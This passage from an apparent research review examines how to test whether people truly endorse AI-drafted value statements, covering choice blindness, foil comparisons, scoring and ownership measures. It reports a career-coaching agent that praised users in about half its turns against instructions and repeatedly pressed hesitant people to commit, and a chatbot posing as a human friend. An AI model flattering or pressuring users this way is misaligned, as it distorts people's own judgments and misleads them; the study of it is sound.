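The label "undetected" also covers different responses to a swap. Wu used language models to work out which reply each justification referred to, then checked the results by hand. In 21% of the swaps, the reasons came from the substituted reply, so these are the clear cases of someone adopting its content. One annotator had picked an answer saying that Lucifer is called the "morning star" after the planet Venus. The substitute called Lucifer itself a planet, and the annotator praised it for its "specific and accurate information".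 In 34.5% of the swaps the reasons fitted the original choice instead, and in 35.5% they were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people described the manipulation in the closing questionnaire although they had never objected to a swap.

None of these experiments swapped a statement of the participant's own values, so we should not assume that 91% of such swaps would go undetected. Wu's annotators were reading both replies for the first time and had no stake in either. Many of their preferences were probably close to arbitrary, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When they saw the substitute a few seconds later, they had little to check it against except the memory of a slight preference. People can usually check a statement of their moral views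 against more than that, such as arguments they have had about those views and decisions they based on them. This may partly explain why people detected about 41% of the reversals in the Swedish moral survey but only 9% of the swaps in Wu's study, although the studies also differ in setting and in what they counted as detection.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to notice a swap when they care about the subject. In one experiment, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) found that personal relevance did not help participants notice swaps.

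The value on a values card may be familiar to the participant, but the wording is new. They would probably notice a card that stated the opposite of what they believe. A small addition, such as the feelings of loyalty on the "Religious Adherence" card, is easier to miss, and an omission is easier still. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) point out in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that people can reject an AI system's choice only if they notice it. In one of their examples, someone searched for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. The automated answer gave high rates for women over 35 but left out the even higher rate for younger women and the fact that all the figures came from fertility treatment. The numbers surprised the searcher, but she took them as confirmation of what she already suspected, because nothing on the page showed that anything was missing. Similarly,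 a participant who talked about other people's feelings in the interview could assume a card covers them when it never mentions them.

### When the altered answer becomes the person's view

Several experiments suggest that an alteration people overlook can change their opinions as well as make the data inaccurate. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey, then asked about the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards. Attitudes had moved towards the altered answers both times, and considerably further among participants who had also been asked to argue for those answers.

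Memories can shift in a similar way. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping, answered questions about it, discussed their answers, some of which the researchers had secretly changed, and then filled in a second questionnaire. When people had not noticed a change, 68% of their later answers moved towards it, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people are more likely to overlook a change to an answer they were unsure of, and would have been more likely to revise that answer anyway. Still, the result matters for values interviews, which often build a card from a story the participant remembers.

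Changes to individual answers don't always affect larger commitments. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to place them in the opposite political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some then shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik and colleagues tried to reproduce this shift in Argentina and failed. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance. In the face-to-face version, nobody who had intended to vote for one of the two candidates changed their mind. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party, and others decided that the questions had missed their real political beliefs. A values card is probably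 more like a single survey answer than a vote, because few people have publicly committed to a list of things they attend to.

These findings create a problem for a researcher who checks a high rating by asking the participant to explain why the card is right. If arguing for an altered answer makes people adopt it, the explanation could produce the endorsement that the researcher is trying to measure. It would be safer to collect the rating first, or to ask what is wrong with the card before asking what is right with it.

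### People who notice and say nothing

In most of this research, a swap counts as undetected unless the participant says something. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice and keep quiet. They asked 64 people to choose between pictures on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. One group saw landscapes and other colour photographs, and the other saw faces. Participants objected to 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces.

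Afterwards the researchers showed everyone all the pairs again and asked which ones they had swapped. Participants identified 83% of the swapped photographs they had not reported, but only 29% of the faces. Across both groups, they identified 135 of 206 unreported swaps, or about 65%. Their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, had also widened more for swapped pictures than for genuine choices, even when they did not object. Many of those who at first stayed silent thought they had pressed the wrong key or the program had made a mistake. Nine of the ten who never objected took the swaps to be part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen, so a fluent justification does not show that someone was unaware of the swap.

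The memory test may overstate how much people noticed at the time. Someone who sees a pair again can work out which picture they would have preferred and remember that they had to explain the other one. Eight swaps in thirty trials is also a lot, and people objected more often as the experiment went on. But 30 of the 41 people in the photograph group mentioned the swaps before the researchers told them anything, so people had clearly noticed at least some of the swaps they did not object to. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may not carry over to studies with paper and magic tricks, but they see no reason why people in those studies should be worse at noticing mismatches.

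This dispute matters a great deal for theories of self-knowledge but changes very little for a study that records only a rating, because the person who misses a wrong line on a card and the person who sees it and lets it pass both tick 4 or 5. Wu makes a similar point about annotation platforms, which collect people's choices but not their pupil size. If anything, silent noticing is more worrying for endorsement research. Someone who knows that a line is not theirs and approves it anyway is agreeing out of politeness. The rating does not show this, though they could have told the researcher if asked differently.

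People who don't notice a problem need something to compare the card with, such as the transcript of their interview, while people who notice but stay silent need an easy way to object. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) gives a hint of how much making it easier to object might help. Participants corrected only 12% of the alterations when the researchers used a magic trick on a paper survey, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. People may assume that the answers on a paper form are their own because they don't expect paper to change, whereas they are used to computer errors. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, telling participants that the chatbot often gets details wrong would make it easier for them to correct a card.

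### Matching each mechanism to a check

| Mechanism | Check | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Reversed items | People agree that the card covers what matters to them and also that it misses something important. |
| Politeness | A different asker | Ratings fall and spread out when someone other than the drafting chatbot collects them. |
| Flattering generality | Foils | People accept cards written for others about as often as their own. |
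| Choice blindness | A disclosed alteration | People approve a card with one changed line, then want the original back when they learn of the change. |

Reversing a survey item is simple, but the reverse of a values card is usually a value nobody would hold, such as not caring whether the girl has anyone wise to talk to. It makes more sense to keep the card and reverse the question, asking some participants whether the card represents them and others whether it misrepresents them. For the second check, participants have to believe that the asker is separate, and a new page on the same website, written in the same friendly tone, might not convince them. Foils need to cover the same topic and sound as appealing as the real card, or people will reject them for being off topic or less appealing.

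A disclosed alteration takes the most care. The researcher changes one line of a finished card, records the rating, reveals the change and asks again. Since unnoticed alterations can influence attitudes for at least a week, the researcher should restore the original line promptly and should not ask participants to defend the false one. The researcher can avoid the deception by warning people that one line is not theirs and asking them to find it, but this tests whether they can recognise their own values when they try. Participants who find the line may still overlook one like it in an ordinary interview. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swapped faces immediately if told to look for them.

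Some participants will keep the changed line after they learn about it. It may describe what they care about better than the chatbot's first draft did, or they may be defending the text only because they have already approved it. The researcher would have to ask them again later to find out which.

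## Would people pick their own statement from plausible alternatives?

A participant who gives their values card 5 out of 5 might also have given another person's card a 5. A researcher can check by showing the card beside foils, which are alternatives that did not come from the participant, and measuring how much more often people accept or choose their own (discrimination). Nobody appears to have run this test on values cards yet. A few studies have run similar tests, and their results depend heavily on which alternatives people see and what they are asked about them.

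### Ways to set up the comparison

The simplest design keeps the usual rating and adds foils. Participants rate four or five cards in random order without knowing which one came from their own interview. They can accept two cards if both fit, and the researcher can see whether they accept everything. But people who rate generously will give several cards a 5, and the data won't show which of those they prefer.

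In a forced choice, participants pick which of four cards best expresses what they care about, so they can't agree with everything. But someone who dislikes all four still has to pick one, and someone who holds two of the values has to drop one. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues felt "conflicted" about such a choice because only one of two value profiles included loyalty and reliability. Adding a "none of these" option and asking for a runner-up would reveal some of these cases.

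A full ranking separates near misses from bad misses. If a participant ranks their own card second out of six, the card is probably close to right, but a forced choice would count it as a miss, the same as a card ranked last. If participants ranked the cards at random, their own cards would average position 3.5. Ranking six cards takes a lot of reading, though, and the order of the bottom three may mean very little.

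Researchers can also ask participants to write their own statement before they see the model's draft, and then to choose between the two. This design has no foil, since both texts are meant to express the participant's own values. It tests whether the model's wording improves on the participant's. Edelman and Klingefjord claimed that their cards did this but gave no number. Participants may favor the text they know they wrote, while the model's text will usually be more polished. Putting both texts in the same format and correcting the participant's spelling would reduce the difference in polish, but not participants' preference for their own text.

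Whatever the design, the order of the options should vary between participants. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found order effects even in language models, which chose between their own earlier answer and alternatives supplied by the researchers. All 17 eligible model configurations preferred their own answer, but the position of the options changed the choice rate in every one.

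### How close the foils should be

Suppose a participant's card is "Igniting Curiosity", a real card from the parenting scenario in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial. It lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. The table gives a foil of each kind for this card, and the last two foils are invented.

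| Foil | Example | What the participant can use to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A card about phrasings that others could misread | The topic |
| Same topic | "Inspiring Discipline", which lists role models and strategies for instilling discipline | The general approach to parenting |
| Near neighbour | A card about noticing which subjects a child returns to unprompted | The particular things to attend to |
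| Subtly altered | "Igniting Curiosity" with "passions" changed to "useful skills" | One phrase |

Random foils are too easy to rule out. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes talking about homework will pick the card about children, whether or not it describes their values. Same-topic foils show whether the card matches the participant's side of a disagreement. The abortion pilot by Fish and colleagues showed about this much, since its participants could tell the two sides apart but not the similar pro-choice statements.

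The most useful alternatives to show alongside a person's own values card are similar cards, because the case for using cards is that they capture something more specific than "honesty" or "good parenting". The Moral Graph Elicitation trial could have supplied such alternatives, because the cards that its software considered as matches and then rejected are similar by construction.

A subtly altered foil tests a single line, so it could catch small additions like the feelings of loyalty on the "Religious Adherence" card. However, people may choose the foil because they didn't read closely. For the swapped chatbot replies, Wu used only pairs that differed by more than about a tenth, measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other. Changing one phrase on a values card would probably fall below that threshold.

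Any of these foils may be true of a participant even though it did not come from them. A parent who cares about curiosity may also care about discipline, and can sincerely accept both cards. The rate at which people accept foils is therefore closer to an upper limit on polite agreement than a measure of it.

### Answers and profiles from a month of chat

*AI and My Values* comes closest to a foil study with human participants. Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own networks. The participants chatted for a month with "Day", a chatbot that posed as a human friend and had no instructions to ask about values.

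In one part of the interview that followed, participants read four AI-written answers to each of five questions. One question was about wealth, another was about community versus individual freedom, and participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend. For each question, the AI wrote one answer imitating the participant based on the chats, one based only on their scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, one based on random values, and one expressing the opposite of their views. Participants rated how much each answer was "like me" from 1 to 6, without knowing how the AI had produced it.

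| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants did not accept every answer, but how much they preferred the chat-based answers depended on the alternative. On participants' own questions, the chat-based answers scored 2.56 points higher than the opposite answers but only 1.13 points higher than the random ones. Some participants said they gave the random answers middling scores because they were "nice" or general enough to fit any values, which looks like a mild Forer effect.

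The opposite answers were easy to spot, sometimes because of their style. In one printed example, the opposite answer is in stiff, formal prose ("I would posit") while the other three are chatty. Even so, one participant gave a 6 to both the answer that imitated him and the answer meant to oppose him, and explained that "they're not contradictory".

Participants then compared charts of their 19 values, two at a time, again without knowing the source. They first compared their questionnaire chart with an inverted version of itself, in which a value two points above their average became one two points below it. They did the same with the chart a model had inferred from their chats. These two rounds tested whether people preferred their own chart to an altered one, but the researchers give no percentages for them. In the last round, participants chose between the questionnaire chart and the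 model's chart, and 75% preferred the questionnaire chart. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so it is reasonably safe to conclude that most people like these would prefer the questionnaire chart, but not that three-quarters would.

Both charts in the last round described the participant, so neither was a foil, and the result compares two ways of describing the same person. The questionnaire had an advantage because participants had answered it themselves. Some who preferred the model's chart doubted their questionnaire answers. One had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale and that she would be more opinionated if she did it again. The percentages may also make the choices look firmer than they were. One participant is recorded as preferring the questionnaire chart, but the paper quotes him saying the model's chart was better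 than the one from his survey.

After the blind choice, the researchers revealed which chart was which and let participants read the model's reasoning for every item. The model had underrated one man's concern for his country's security because the subject never came up in the chats, and he had preferred his questionnaire chart. The model's explanation, written in his voice, was that national security was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

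Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. He may also have noticed something true, since a person can care about national security without often thinking about it. But the explanation did not distinguish caring about the topic from thinking about it often, and it persuaded him even though the model had no evidence on the topic. A foil study should therefore record each participant's choice before they read an argument for any of the options.

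Only five people in the study preferred the model's chart, so at least eight of the 13 participants who ended up convinced that AI can understand human values had judged the questionnaire's picture of them to be better. Eighteen participants agreed that a map of topics from their chats was accurate, but this map was separate from the chart, and they had no rival map to compare it with. Believing that AI can understand human values, or approving of something it produced, is evidently a poor guide to which description a person would choose.

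### Recognising the text instead of the value

Participants in the study could sometimes identify the chat-based answers by their details. One recognised her "exact words", and another said that mentions of national parks and a fear of heights made an answer feel personal. But someone could recognise an answer by such details without sharing the opinion in it.

Memory is a bigger problem for values cards, because participants have usually read their card, perhaps edited it, and approved it. If that card appears among three unfamiliar ones, nearly everyone will pick the one they read a few minutes ago. Participants would seem almost perfect at telling their own card from the others, even if they had approved it out of politeness.

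The solution is to paraphrase every option, using the same model and prompt for the participant's card and the foils. The model keeps each card's instructions about what to attend to, but changes the title and wording, removes details from the participant's own stories, and makes the cards similar in length and tone. Researchers can also make a foil familiar by having participants read it earlier in the session, for example to judge how clear it is. If people still choose their own card over that foil, familiarity can't fully explain the choice.

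A paraphrase may change what the card directs a person to attend to. The participant may then be right to reject it, and the researcher would wrongly record a failure. Independent readers should therefore check each paraphrase against its original. This check isn't enough when a foil is a subtly altered version of the card, because the paraphrase may change the card more than the alteration did. In that case it is better for the model to draft the card without showing it to participants, so that they first see it among the alternatives.

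### What the scores would mean

Here is an invented example. Suppose 90% of participants accept their own card and 78% accept a foil. Discrimination is then 12 percentage points. To work out how much a single yes is worth as evidence, divide one rate by the other:

0.90 / 0.78 ≈ 1.15

People say yes to 90% of their own cards and 78% of foils, so the likelihood ratio of a yes is about 1.15. If a researcher shows someone either their own card or a foil, with equal probability, a yes raises the probability that the card is their own from 50% to only about 54% (1.15 / 2.15). A no is more informative. People say no to 10% of their own cards and 22% of foils, a ratio of about 0.45, so a no lowers the probability to about 31%.

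If people accepted only 30% of foils, the likelihood ratio of a yes would be 3, and the probability would rise to 75%. The acceptance rate for people's own cards is 90% in both cases, so readers can't interpret it unless the study also reports the acceptance rate for foils.

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that participants choose from four cards and 70% pick their own. Pure guessing would give 25%. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

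(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

This could mean that 60% of participants know their card and the other 40% guess. A quarter of the guessers, or 10% of all participants, would guess correctly, so 70% would be correct overall. With 100 participants, sampling error alone gives the corrected score a range of roughly 0.48 to 0.72.

The correction also assumes that someone who is guessing is equally likely to pick any of the four cards. If two of the foils are too implausible for anyone to choose, guessers will be right half the time and the corrected score falls to 0.40. The participant's card may also be the most attractive of the four. To check this, researchers can show the same four cards to strangers and ask which one best expresses what *they* care about. If 40% of strangers choose the participant's card, that is a fairer baseline than 25%, and the corrected score is 0.50.

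These scores describe groups. One correct choice from four is weak evidence about an individual, because a guesser would be right a quarter of the time. If someone has made cards for three different values and picks the right one from a separate set of four each time, the evidence is much stronger, because a guesser would get all three right only about 1.6% of the time.

### Choosing among other people's cards

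In one step of the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mix of cards, some from the scenario they had discussed and some from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios. The researchers read this as evidence that the values generalise. They argue that if a value made sense only in the situation it came from, people discussing another situation would not have chosen it.

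This is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the software selected the cards. It took 24 cards that were popular or recent, ranked them by closeness in meaning to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A card from another scenario therefore had a good chance of appearing only if it already resembled what the participant had said about theirs. A participant talking about homework, for example, would rarely have seen cards closely tied to the January 6th riot. The finding is therefore that cards similar to the participant's own do equally well whichever scenario they come from.

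This step can't produce a discrimination score, because participants judged which values were wise to apply, not which were their own. It does suggest that people are willing to pass over cards, since they left more than 60% of these unchosen even though the software had picked them for their similarity to the participant's own. By contrast, 95% of those offered a single merged card said it represented them well. This gap may exaggerate how much having a choice makes people more selective, because the merged cards had passed a stricter similarity test and people usually tick fewer items in a list than they accept one at a time.

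### A fair position or a better value

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the trial's 89% figure in two ways. In the main text, participants only judged whether their own value had ended up in a fair position. The appendix says people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. If that were what the figure meant, it would be much more relevant here.

A participant can give different answers to these questions. A candidate who loses an election may accept that the count was fair and still think she was the better choice. Similarly, a participant may think their value's position fairly reflects how others voted and still hold that value. Someone might also prefer the winning value but feel that their own deserved more votes.

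If 89% of these participants endorsed the winner ahead of their own value, only about 11% would pick their own card in a forced choice between the two, far below the 50% expected from guessing. That would mean either that the graph contained values people recognise as better, or that people give up their own cards very easily. If the question was about fairness, we can't infer from the figure which card they would choose. The fairness reading is safer because the abstract also describes the 89% in those terms.

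The votes on the generated stories don't settle the question either. The software added a link to the graph when a majority agreed that the person in a story had become wiser. The finished graph has 100 links and only one small cycle, so the votes were fairly consistent. But GPT-4 had written each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Giving half the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction would test this. If majorities approved of the change in both directions, that would show the stories were swaying them.

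### Rankings of statements for a group

Ranking is already used for statements that speak for a group. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for common ground among people who disagree. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains that participants write their opinions, rank several AI-written group statements and criticise the top-ranked one, which the machine then revises. One language model drafts the candidates and another predicts how far people will endorse them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the machine outperformed human mediators in a large UK study.

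A group statement needs wide appeal because it has no single owner, but wide appeal in a personal value statement is a reason for suspicion, since the card may suit nearly everyone. If a values interviewer picked drafts by predicted endorsement, as the Habermas Machine does, people would probably accept their own cards more often. They would also accept more foils, because other people's cards would have been selected the same way. Discrimination between own cards and foils could therefore fall while the headline rating rose.

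The critique stage would be more useful to borrow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that statements revised after critiques won more approval, even after the researchers controlled for participants' extra time and effort. A values study could similarly ask each person to choose between unlabeled paraphrases of the first draft of their card and the version revised to address their objections. If people can't tell which is better, their edits probably made little difference to the content.

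### When someone else's statement is better

People may also be right to prefer a foil, because it expresses what they meant better than their own card does. Few people can describe their values well on the first attempt. Klingefjord and colleagues allow for this in their definition of wisdom. For a given person and context, one value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first clarifies what was important about the second. A parent whose card is about discipline might pick the card about curiosity because they now see that they wanted discipline to give their child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to do that.

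A participant who chooses a foil may therefore still have sincerely approved of their own card. To find out what the choice means, researchers can ask separately which statement best describes how the participant has been choosing and which one they want to guide them from now on. A participant who picks their own card for the first question and the foil for the second has probably changed their mind about something. If they pick the foil for both, they may have found better words, or the interviewer may have misunderstood them.

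The pattern across participants would also help show why people switch cards. If they want a better expression of their own value, they should mostly move to near neighbours of their card, so people with different values should end up with different cards. If they are attracted by the prose, they should gather on the same one or two cards wherever they started. The researcher can then treat the adopted statement as the participant's own and test it in the same way, reworded and among new foils. Participants who chose it for its content should be able to find it again, while those who only liked a phrase will no longer have that phrase to guide them.

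## Do questions about ownership measure more than agreement?

Someone can pick their own values card out of a set of foils and still hold the value only because they would feel guilty without it. A comparison shows which statement fits a person best, but not why they hold the value or whether it feels like their own. Psychologists have developed questionnaires about both for goals, career plans and written text. Researchers do not seem to have tried any of them on machine-drafted value statements. The closest evidence comes from goals and plans people worked out with a model, and text a model wrote for them.

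### Why a person holds a goal

Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, define self-concordance as a goal's consistency with the person's developing interests and core values. People would find it hard to judge that consistency directly, so the questionnaire asks for their reasons. The reasons indicate the perceived locus of causality, which is whether people feel the cause of their action lies within or outside them. Ehrlich and colleagues (2024), in *Self concordance theory and the goal striving reasons framework*, classify two kinds of reason as autonomous and two as controlled.

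| Reason | "I pursue this goal because..." | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | I enjoy it or find it stimulating | Added |
| Identified | I really identify with it | Added |
| Introjected | I would feel ashamed, guilty or anxious if I didn't | Subtracted |
| External | somebody else wants me to, or the situation compels it | Subtracted |

People rate how much each reason applies to them. The worksheet *reasons for goals*, which is based on the scale, uses ratings from 1 to 9. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) used ratings from 1 to 5, which give scores from −8 to +8.

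Take the parent who shouts at home but approves of a card about patience, and suppose his goal is to be more patient. He doesn't enjoy being patient (intrinsic 2), thinks it very important (identified 5), feels terrible whenever he fails (introjected 5) and gets an occasional remark from his wife (external 2). His score is:

(2 + 5) − (5 + 2) = 0

He would probably give the card itself 5 out of 5, so the self-concordance score provides information that the agreement rating doesn't. Watson's account also requires this kind of information.

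The formula suits goals better than values, though. Someone who tells friends painful truths purely out of conviction, without enjoying it, can score at most (1 + 5) − (1 + 1) = 4, while someone with an absorbing hobby can score 8. A study of values cards should report the four answers separately, as some researchers already do with related questionnaires.

The scale has better support than most endorsement ratings because researchers have linked it to later behavior. In Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, which makes them more likely to attain those goals, and they gain more well-being when they do. Studies of academic motivation in the United States and Russia also found that people's answers separate into the expected kinds of reason.

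Schimpf and colleagues tested whether using a chatbot to set goals changes self-concordance scores. They asked 517 employed adults in the UK and US to set three career goals. Some set them directly, some after a written questionnaire, and some in conversation with "Leon", a career coach that ran on Claude Sonnet. Among the 323 people in the final analysis, self-concordance averaged 1.91 and hardly differed between the groups.

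People liked Leon much more than the form for entering goals directly, rating it 0.86 standard deviations higher when asked whether they would recommend the system to a friend. If self-concordance scores mainly reflected gratitude for a pleasant conversation, they should have risen too. Across all participants, the correlation between willingness to recommend the system and self-concordance was only 0.17.

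However, the score didn't detect pressure from the chatbot either. Leon's users felt more strongly than direct-entry users that the system would hold them accountable for their goals, by 0.68 standard deviations. The correlation between this feeling and self-concordance was −0.01, although outside pressure might be expected to lower self-concordance. Perhaps people don't think of a chatbot when an item mentions "somebody else". Self-concordance also failed to predict progress two weeks later. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that it may matter more over months, and that there was little room for improvement because everyone had chosen their own goals.

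### Feeling settled on a plan

Identity researchers distinguish making a commitment from identifying with it. A student who decides to become a nurse has made a commitment. She identifies with it to the extent that the plan feels right for her and fits her interests and values. The Dimensions of Identity Development Scale (DIDS), a 25-item questionnaire, measures both. Much of the support for the scale comes from studies in which people who identify with their commitments also report higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms, so the evidence is largely based on comparing self-reports with each other.

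Serena Soh and colleagues used this scale in a randomised trial of career reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial and analyses its conversations. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, finding a way past an obstacle, planning three steps and imagining their future selves. Some did this by talking with a GPT-4o agent, and others answered nearly identical questions in a static journal. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished.

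In the larger study, agent users ended slightly lower than journal users on identification with commitment (standardised β = −.07) and slightly higher on career doubt (β = .04). If the two groups were about the same size and the researchers standardised all the variables in the usual way, a β of −.07 means the group averages were 0.14 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen journal user would then score higher on identification than a randomly chosen agent user about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. For doubt, the agent user would score higher about 52% of the time. A simple comparison of 224 people couldn't reliably detect differences this small, so the trial presumably gained precision from surveying the same people repeatedly. Soh and colleagues also hadn't preregistered career doubt, which was an exploratory outcome.

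Lower identification isn't always a bad result. A 25-year-old who arrives certain that she wants to be a lawyer because her father is one might leave less certain but with a more considered commitment. Some of the trial's results fit this reading. Agent users scored higher on career flexibility, and a month later they had explored a wider range of careers (β = .13). But they scored lower on sense of purpose in life and on exploration in depth, which is how carefully people examine the plans they already have. If the agent had unsettled people by making them think harder about their plans, exploration in depth should have gone up.

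The same ambiguity would affect a study of values. If a participant identifies less with a value after an interview, the interview may have confused them or shown them a real problem with the value. A researcher would have to ask what changed to tell which had happened.

### Praise and pressure in the transcripts

To find out what the agent had done to produce these differences, Nepal and colleagues had language models label all 17,930 turns from the two studies. They first checked the models' labels against those of two human coders.

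In the larger study, the agent praised or reassured the participant in 51.7% of its turns, although it was instructed not to "automatically validate everything the user says". About 40% of the praise was as brief as "Great", and praise came roughly as often after minimal answers as after thoughtful ones. The agent was also instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns and never challenged 55% of participants.

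The researchers found no link between praise and any outcome, even though praise seems likely to encourage polite agreement. The share of turns containing praise ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. People who started out doubtful drew more praise, which explains why more praise at first seemed to go with more doubt. Since everyone received some praise, the data can't show how people would fare with an agent that gave none.

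The agent pressed each participant to settle on a goal, strategy or step about ten times over the four days. Those it pressed more often tended to end up more doubtful (β = .25), even after the researchers accounted for initial doubt, age and gender. This result, based on data from 107 people, was the only one of 32 tests to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. The link was weaker in the student sample and could easily have been due to chance.

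These links are observational, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of praise or pressure. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so an indecisive person would have received more requests and might have ended up doubtful anyway. Nepal and colleagues say that pressure is the best-supported explanation in their data but hasn't been proven to be the cause.

People declined to choose in about 15% of their answers to the agent's requests. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Participants worded these commitments about half a point less firmly than other commitments on a five-point scale. This is relevant to values interviews because the chatbot in the "Religious Adherence" interview also asked again after a no. A study could easily record how many times its interviewer asked before a participant agreed, and treat a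 yes on the third request as weaker evidence than a yes on the first.

The trial provides less evidence about machine-drafted wording, because participants in the larger study wrote their own summaries and rarely borrowed the agent's language. Only two of their 6,491 turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's previous two turns.

### Goals a model wrote

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes it from legal ownership. The idea comes from research on organisations, where employees can feel that a project belongs to them even though the company owns it. People develop this feeling by controlling a thing, putting their own ideas and effort into it, and knowing it intimately.

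*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) measured this feeling for goals that a model had written. In the study, 470 Americans each wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from what they had written, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

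Four items measured ownership, including "I feel like these are my goals" and "It is difficult for me to think of these goals as being mine" (reverse-scored). Participants also rated whether each goal reflected what they truly wanted and used a slider to show how much they felt they had authored the goals.

| Average answer | Goals they wrote | Goals GPT-5.2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The goal reflects what I truly want (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
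| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| I authored these goals (0–100) | 95 | 36 |

GPT-5.2's goals were more specific and measurable, and human raters agreed that they were better formed, yet people were much less inclined to call them their own. Good wording therefore doesn't always lead people to see a goal as theirs. The average ownership score for the model's goals was close to the middle of the scale, and individual answers varied widely, so these scores did not show the ceiling effect that makes the Moral Graph Elicitation ratings hard to interpret.

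Whether ownership differs from agreement is less clear. The item about what people truly want is essentially an endorsement rating, and it fell along with ownership. Once Chi and colleagues accounted for ownership statistically, who had written the goals made no further difference to this rating. They conclude that people want a goal less *because* it feels less like theirs. But the same result would appear if the two measures largely reflected one attitude. Participants answered both in the same session, and someone who doesn't want a goal is unlikely to call it "mine".

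The model's goals may also have fit people poorly. The reflection questions covered significant moments of the past year and deliberately avoided goals, so GPT-5.2's goals were based on guesses about what people wanted next. Someone who wrote about a parent's illness might have received a goal about exercise. A low ownership score would then accurately reflect that mismatch, whoever had written the goal. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could have everyone write goals first, then give half of them a model's rewording of those goals. This would also be closer to a values interview, in which people talk about what matters to them and can ask for changes to the card.

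The best evidence that ownership items measure something useful comes from people's later actions. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals GPT-5.2 wrote, and ownership partly accounted for the difference. The actions were self-reported, as ownership was, but participants had to describe each one, which makes it harder to say yes just to be polite.

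The drop in ownership was also about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their own abilities than among those with high confidence. Two participants could therefore give the same card different ownership scores because one is more ready to claim anything a machine writes for them. Having each person rate several cards would help separate this tendency from their view of a particular card.

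### Signing without owning

People sometimes put their names to text that doesn't feel like theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of personalised text that an AI system had written for them, but did not publicly declare the AI as its author either. The researchers expected personalisation to matter, since text in a person's own style might feel more like theirs, but it made no difference to this effect. People did feel more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

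Part of the reason may be that people don't think software can own text. Participants credited ownership more readily to ghostwriters they believed were human than to AI ones. People who don't feel that a text is theirs may therefore not see leaving their name on it as quite a lie, because there is nobody else to credit.

Submitting a values card for the moral graph resembles signing such a text. Draxler and colleagues' result suggests that participants could have submitted a card without feeling that it was theirs, so submission alone is weak evidence of ownership.

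Joshi and Vogel found in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) that people feel more ownership of AI-assisted text when they write longer, more detailed prompts. They also describe earlier work in which people felt less ownership when an AI system acted as the writer than as an editor.

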